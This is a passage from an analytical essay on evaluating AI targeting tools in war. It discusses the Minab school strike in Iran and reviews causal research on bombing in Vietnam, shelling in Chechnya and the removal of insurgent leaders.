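On the first day of the war, at least one Tomahawk missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials who put the toll at 168 or more. The building was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

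The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation by late November, so what is known of the cause comes from officials speaking to journalists. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called in July for the findings to be released. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that a related intelligence review had been delayed.

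According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and planners reportedly used seven-year-old images. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting that might have caught the error.

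Reports differ on how much AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials blamed flawed intelligence, old images and staffing cuts as well as overreliance on AI. The headline mentions only AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the US reporting, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

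Months before those reports, Shanahan had told the panel that he doubted AI was the root cause. He thought the school was on a standing list of targets and that people had failed to notice the change, though he acknowledged having few facts. His explanation is compatible with the later reports, because an old database could have supplied the wrong target and staff who trusted Maven to find such mistakes could have checked less carefully.

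Minab shows how a reason not to strike can exist in one system and never reach the people or software working from another. Training a model on the target database would not have helped, because the database did not contain the analyst's warning. Minab is not evidence that selective labels caused a wrong recommendation, since none of the public accounts suggests that a model trained on past strikes chose the school.

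Minab also illustrates Suchman's distinction between hitting a target and choosing a legitimate one. If planners aimed at the building, the strike would count as a success unless somebody corrected the label. The scale of the killing drew journalists and investigators, but smaller mistakes among the other targets struck that day may have received no such scrutiny.

At the panel, Feldstein estimated that a force striking 1,000 targets in a day has about 70 seconds for each decision. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 gives 86 seconds, but neither figure measures how long anyone examined the school, because planners choose and review such targets before a war begins. The public does not know how long they spent reviewing the school.

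### What a fair evaluation would compare

Larry Lewis, who worked on the RAND study, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, and that whether a human or a machine makes the decision matters less. Shanahan wants any such check to compare people working alone, the machine alone and the two together. He also warned against assuming that people make few mistakes while expecting machines to be infallible.

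These comparisons should start from nominations, because a tool can change the number of strikes as well as how well each one goes. In a hypothetical example, two groups of officers each review 500 similar nominations, and assessors follow every case for 30 days.

| | Officers alone | Officers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 500 | 500 |
| Strikes | 100 | 250 |
| Strikes that kill civilians | 10 (10%) | 20 (8%) |
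| Enemy attacks linked to any of the 500 cases | 30 | 26 |

Each strike is safer with the tool, so an assessor who looked only at strikes would recommend buying it. But the force needs all four rows to see that, across all 500 nominations, the tool leads to ten more strikes that kill civilians and four fewer enemy attacks. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many people died in each strike and attack, and on how a government weighs those deaths.

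A force can assess the tool separately from its officers by saving each recommendation before any officer sees it. This works well for checking whether the tool identified the target correctly, provided that later intelligence establishes what the target was. It works less well for judging the results of recommended strikes, because if the tool recommends a strike and the officers wait, nobody will learn how that strike would have gone.

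Some tests don't require new strikes. For example, developers could give a tool the Minab file as it stood before the war, then add the 2019 warning or a current public map and see whether it flags the building. They would have to include many correctly identified military sites, because otherwise a tool that flags everything would pass. Such a test could measure whether the tool detects outdated information, but not whether attacking the correctly identified sites was wise.

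Assessors would also have to look equally hard for harm in both groups. If a tool raises the number of strikes from 100 to 250 and the number of assessors stays the same, each strike gets less attention, and recorded harm per strike may fall for that reason alone. A force could avoid this by investigating the same share of strikes in each group, chosen at random. The investigations would use outside reports, and the assessors would not know whether the officers had the tool.

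## What studies of missed, withheld and replaced strikes have found

Chance sometimes decides who is attacked, as when a shell lands on one village and not on a similar one nearby, or a bomb explodes after its target has changed cars. Researchers can then compare cases that differ in little except the strike and estimate what would have happened without it, which no strike record contains. The clearest studies of this kind concern wars that predate today's targeting tools, but one involves a computer whose grades influenced where aircraft dropped bombs.

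### The computer that graded hamlets in Vietnam

In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began the Hamlet Evaluation System, which graded rural settlements from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). At first, American district advisers chose the grades. Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' impressions did not always match actual conditions, so the US government hired a consulting firm to write an algorithm. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed that algorithm and used a quirk in it to measure the effects of bombing.

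Advisers and local officials answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and others quarterly. The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it started with the five grades equally likely, then used Bayes's rule to update those chances after every answer. This required a table of how likely each answer was in a hamlet of each grade.

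Suppose, with invented figures, that one question is whether insurgents collect taxes. The answer "no" has a 90% chance in an A hamlet, 70% in a B, 50% in a C, 30% in a D and 10% in an E. After a "no", the chances that the hamlet belongs to each grade are 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%. An A counts as five points and an E as one, so the topic score is

5(0.36) + 4(0.28) + 3(0.20) + 2(0.12) + 1(0.04) = 3.8,

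which the computer rounds to 4, or B.

The real probabilities came from a survey of officers in the field. Their answers varied widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme and averaged the rest. The computer combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade. Planners saw only that grade for each hamlet and used it, along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops, to assign weekly bombing missions.

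The algorithm did not learn from strikes, so selective labels could not have biased it. But it is an early case of a machine-generated score guiding the use of force, at a time when planners were under pressure to work faster. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions to assign a flight. The military shortened that process as the air war grew, and over half of all air attacks in South Vietnam were not based on real-time intelligence.

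Rounding made the study possible. A topic score of 4.4999 became a 4 and a score of 4.5001 became a 5, and that difference could change a hamlet's overall grade. The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin recalculated them from archived tapes and the original probability tables. They then compared hamlets just above a threshold with hamlets just below one, about 12,200 in all.

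Air or artillery fire hit inhabited areas in an average of 28% of months. In the quarter after grading, the share was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it. There was no such gap before the grading, or after a trial run in 1969, when the computer produced grades but nobody sent them to planners. Ground operations, naval attacks and development teams did not follow the grades, so any later difference between the two groups of hamlets probably came from the bombing.

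The bombing helped the insurgents. Compared with no bombing, the average amount made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have an active squad of local guerrillas (such squads were present 38% of the time overall). It also made attacks on local forces, officials or civilians 9 points more likely in a given month, and made the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes.

These figures are much larger than the differences that Dell and Querubin observed directly. Over the rest of the war, hamlets just below a threshold came under fire in 4.4 percentage points more months than those just above. Their results imply that the same hamlets were about 4.5 points more likely to have a guerrilla squad nearby. The average hamlet came under fire in 26% of months, so the estimate is roughly

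(4.5 / 4.4) × 26 = 27 points.

This scaling assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the bombing. The margin of error is also wide, from about 5 to 49 points, so the study establishes the direction of the effect much better than its size.

The grades also created a feedback loop, because bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely. In the earlier examples of retraining, a loop could push advice toward striking only if something kept failures out of the data. In Vietnam the data included the failures, but a planner who saw a grade of D had no way to tell whether the hamlet needed bombing or whether bombing had made it worse.

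The advisers who filled in the questionnaires might have exaggerated insurgent activity to justify the bombing, so Dell and Querubin checked their results against military records and opinion surveys, which showed similar patterns. Their comparison would also have been misleading if bombing had merely moved guerrillas to other villages, but they found little sign of effects on villages within 10 kilometers.

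The most important limit for a targeting tool is that the estimate covers only hamlets where the grade changed whether they were bombed. Planners with detailed intelligence on an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade, so the study does not show how those strikes turned out. Its results apply best where a force attacks quickly, with little intelligence and poor accuracy. In the bombing it studied, half the bombs from one common aircraft landed more than 447 feet from the aiming point.

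Even so, this comes closest of the available evidence to measuring the effect of waiting, because the hamlets just above a threshold received fewer bombs but stayed in the war, with the same insurgents and troops nearby.

### Replacing firepower with another strategy

Dell and Querubin also compared the strategies of the US Marines, who commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the Army, which commanded the region next to it. The Army relied on heavy firepower and large raids. The Marines placed small units in villages, worked with local police and militias, and built schools and clinics.

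The comparison covered 302 hamlets within 25 kilometers of the boundary. On the Marine side, the monthly chance of an insurgent attack on a hamlet was 48 percentage points lower, and armed insurgents were present much less often. However, the insurgents' political branch was about equally active on both sides, and any difference in a broader measure of security could have been due to chance.

Before the Marines arrived, the areas on either side of the boundary had similar rates of insurgent attacks. But the Marines differed from the Army in other ways, such as how long officers stayed with combat units, and Dell and Querubin could not rule out that these differences mattered. They also could not separate the effect of using less firepower from the effects of the clinics and local patrols. The result therefore suggests that a whole alternative strategy can outperform heavy firepower, but a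 commander cannot use it to predict what happens if he cancels an airstrike and puts nothing in its place.

### Random shelling in Chechnya

The best-known contrary result comes from Russia's second war in Chechnya. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) studied 159 occasions between 2000 and 2005 on which Russian artillery hit a populated place. One base fired at random times without a specific target to keep insurgents from moving freely, a practice called harassment and interdiction. Much of the shelling from the other base was accidental or done by drunk soldiers. Lyall argues that where the shells landed was therefore close to random.

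He also matched each shelled village with a similar one that Russian forces had not shelled, using features such as population, altitude, poverty, nearby Russian bases and recent insurgent attacks. He then counted attacks in both villages for the 90 days before and after the shelling.

| | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 attacks | 1.50 attacks | −0.61 |
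| Similar unshelled villages | 2.15 attacks | 2.05 attacks | −0.10 |
| Difference | | | −0.51 |

A drop of 0.51 from 2.11 is a 24% reduction. Insurgents did not seem to have moved to neighboring villages, since attacks fell by about 7% in the neighbors of shelled villages and 6% in the neighbors of unshelled ones.

Without a comparison group, evidence can wrongly suggest that violence breeds resistance. Lyall points out that much of the earlier evidence came from people who had joined an insurgency after soldiers harmed them. It lacked similar testimony from people who considered joining but decided against it, which is another form of the selective labels problem. He also describes how the number of partisan bands rose from 39 to 74 around Liakhovo, a Russian village that German troops destroyed in the Second World War. The bands had split up because German violence made it too dangerous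 to gather in large groups, but the increase could be mistaken for a backlash.

The shelling reduced insurgent attacks, and Lyall estimates that the attacks it prevented would have killed about 71 Russian soldiers and allied Chechen fighters. But the shelling itself killed at least 265 people, so it failed badly if success means fewer deaths on all sides over those 90 days. A model trained with insurgent attacks as its label could therefore learn the opposite lesson from one trained on total deaths, even with data from the same villages.

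Lyall does not recommend the practice, which he calls morally abhorrent and a war crime. He also warns against drawing conclusions about the outcome of a war from a 90-day result. He could not compare shelling with an effort to win people over, because the Russian army made none.

Security in Vietnam worsened in the first quarter after the extra bombing, so the short period in Lyall's study does not by itself explain why his result differs. The studies also measured different things, as Lyall counted only attacks, while Dell and Querubin also looked at the presence of guerrillas, taxation and much else. The bombing in Vietnam came from a foreign power and amounted to about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of the South. Results have differed between other wars too. Dell and Querubin cite research which found that insurgent violence rose in Afghanistan after counterinsurgents killed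 civilians, but did not in Iraq.

Neither study offers much evidence about strikes on carefully chosen individuals. Siroky and Dzutsati, who have also studied Russian violence in the region, note that scholars and strategists generally consider selective violence more effective than indiscriminate violence. A targeting tool is supposed to make violence more selective. If it does, the effects of shelling a village at random are a poor guide to its results. If it mostly adds weak targets very quickly, Vietnam may be a better guide.

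### When an attack misses its target

Luck often decides whether an attempt to kill a leader succeeds, even though the choice of target isn't random. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) therefore compares successful and failed attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than in the year after a failed attempt.

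Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) applied the same method to insurgencies, using 118 attempts to kill or capture top leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Of those attempts, 46 succeeded. Luck mattered in some of the failures. In 1996, by one account, Russian agents planted a bomb in the car due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev to a conference, but his itinerary changed and he rode with another driver.

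Governments were 32 percentage points more likely to win in a year when they removed a leader than in a year when every attempt failed, and the campaign was 27 points more likely to end. The evidence on violence is weaker. Johnston found a clear drop in attacks after a leader's removal only after adjusting for the region and the method of attack.

Johnston's data may be missing some failed attempts, because governments have little reason to announce them. He replies that insurgents do have a reason, since a failed attempt makes their leader look clever and the government incompetent. That is plausible when soldiers have just raided a famous leader's house, but less so when the leader never learned that anyone had tried to kill him.

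Comparing strikes that killed a leader with strikes that missed does not show whether striking is better than waiting, because a missed strike can itself kill bystanders, warn the leader and provoke revenge. Suppose a group carries out 10 attacks a month if the government leaves it alone, 14 after a strike that misses its leader and 12 after one that kills him. The group carries out two fewer attacks a month after a hit than after a miss, but two more than if the government had waited. A government that decided to strike based on the comparison of hits and misses would therefore make things worse.

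Johnston recognized this problem and also compared years that had attempts with similar years that had none. Successful attempts still raised the chance of victory by about 29 percentage points, while failed attempts made little difference. This suggests that his main result does not come from failed attempts making matters worse.

But a government may make no attempt in a given year because it does not know where the leader is, rather than because it has decided to wait. If it finds leaders more easily when an insurgency is already collapsing, years with successful attempts will look better for reasons unrelated to the strike. Johnston could match years only on recorded facts, so he describes this part of his results as more speculative.

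Strikes called off at the last moment, such as a mission that a commander canceled because of fog, would be more useful for studying restraint than strikes that failed, such as a bomb that exploded in an empty car. Johnston excluded rumored plots that never went ahead and operations in which the leader escaped before the attempt began, because luck was less likely to explain them, which was sensible for his purpose.

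### Killing a leader or capturing him

Capture is harder to study than killing because much of the research counts both as the same event. In Johnston's main figures, a leader counts as removed whether he was killed or captured. The same is true of the broad measure in Price (2012), *Targeting Top Terrorists*, which covers 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008. Price argues that losing a leader significantly raises the rate at which groups end. That supports removing leaders, but does not by itself show that killing them works better than capturing them.

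Several of the most notable cases were captures. Johnston describes how Peru's Shining Path lost its chance of taking power after police caught its leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992. Italian authorities used information from captured Red Brigades leaders to break up the rest of the group. An airstrike on the same men would have destroyed that information. These cases show that capture can work, but not how often it does, because Johnston picked them as examples of success.

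His data also show how often different methods removed their target:

| Method | Attempts | Leader killed or captured |
|---|---|---|
| Raid or sweep | 25 | 64% |
| Shooting | 34 | 44% |
| Combat operation | 41 | 32% |
| Bombing | 17 | 29% |

Unlike a bomb, soldiers on a raid can take a prisoner. Governments can raid a house in a city they control, but they may have only aircraft to use against a camp in the mountains. A commander planning a bombing therefore cannot assume that sending soldiers instead would double his chances.

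A fair comparison would cover only people whom a force could realistically have either killed or captured. It would count the soldiers and bystanders who died in attempted arrests, and any later attacks that information from prisoners helped prevent. Ukraine's points for captures cannot replace such a comparison, because officials chose the point values.

### Putting the conflicting results together

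Good Authority, a political science website, once ranked research on killing leaders from most to least optimistic and found little consensus. The wider set of studies disagrees even more, partly because they compare different actions:

| Setting | Cases compared | Sample | Main result | What took the place of the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing in South Vietnam | Hamlets just below and just above a threshold | About 12,200 hamlets | Average bombing made a guerrilla squad 27 points more likely | Less bombing |
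| Army and Marines in South Vietnam | Hamlets on either side of a boundary | 302 hamlets | Fewer insurgent attacks on the Marine side | A different strategy |
| Shelling in Chechnya | Shelled villages and similar unshelled ones | 159 pairs | 24% fewer insurgent attacks over 90 days | No shelling |
| Assassination of autocrats | Leaders who died and leaders who survived | Attempts from 1875 to 2004 | A move toward democracy 13 points more likely | A failed attack |
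| Removal of insurgent leaders | Leaders removed and leaders who escaped | 118 attempts | Government victory 32 points more likely | A failed attack |
| Removal of terrorist leaders | Groups that lost leaders and groups that did not | 207 groups | Groups that lost leaders ended at a higher rate | No removal, for whatever reason |

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. The political scientist Jenna Jordan studied the same tactic as Price and reached the opposite conclusion. Defense One (2014) quotes her finding that groups were more likely to fall apart if they had not lost their leaders. Price considers her measure too strict because it counted a removal as successful only if the group collapsed within two years. Unlike Johnston, neither could rely on chance to determine which groups lost leaders, so those groups may have differed from the others in ways that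 the researchers could not measure.

Killing a leader can also improve one outcome while worsening another. Johnston mentions Daniel Byman's observation that Israel's killings of Hamas leaders made the group's attacks less deadly but more frequent. According to Defense One, Max Abrahms and Philip Potter found that militant groups in the Afghanistan-Pakistan region became less discriminating in their attacks after losing leaders. A government could therefore win its campaign sooner, as in Johnston's results, even if more civilians die during it.

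The studies of Vietnam and Chechnya are the most useful for judging what waiting achieves, because some villages in them escaped the extra fire. Their findings are opposite, so neither supports a general rule that striking or waiting works better. The studies of failed attacks are less useful here, even where their evidence is strong, because they don't address a commander's choice of whether to strike at all.

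### From an average to a single decision

These results are all averages over places, groups or campaigns, but a targeting tool usually advises on one case, and an average can hide large differences between cases. The 27-point increase in Vietnam might mean that in every 100 villages, bombing created a guerrilla squad in 27 and never prevented one. It might also mean that bombing created squads in 47 villages and prevented them in 20. A tool that could identify those 20 villages would be valuable, but the average alone cannot show whether there are any.

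Larger samples would not show how bombing affected any single village, since each village was either bombed or spared at a given moment. Researchers can compare averages for narrower groups, such as insecure hamlets or hamlets near a road, but each group contains fewer cases. Only 3% of the hamlets in the main comparison lay near the threshold between security grades D and E, so Dell and Querubin had too little data to say much about the least secure places, where bombing was most common.

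An average can still be a sensible starting point when nothing distinguishes the case. If a force had good evidence that strikes based on weak intelligence usually backfire in a certain region, it could set its tool to require stronger reasons before recommending one there. This would at least replace a guess about the value of waiting with an estimate. The estimate would have to come from a similar war, and it could depend heavily on whether the developers considered Vietnam or Chechnya more similar.

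Modern tools could also produce evidence of this kind. Suppose a tool scores houses from 1 to 100 and sends only those with 80 or more to a commander. Houses that score 79 and 80 should be nearly alike, so a force that followed up both could estimate the effect of crossing the cutoff without assigning any strike at random. The comparison would not be valid if staff could raise a favored target's score to the cutoff. It would also provide little evidence about houses that score far from 80, such as 30 or 99.

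The force would need to keep the scores assigned to houses it did not strike and find out what happened around them. This comparison was possible in Vietnam because advisers kept answering the same questions about each hamlet whether or not aircraft had bombed it. Even then, the military would probably have destroyed the data if lawyers had not subpoenaed the tapes in a lawsuit involving IBM.
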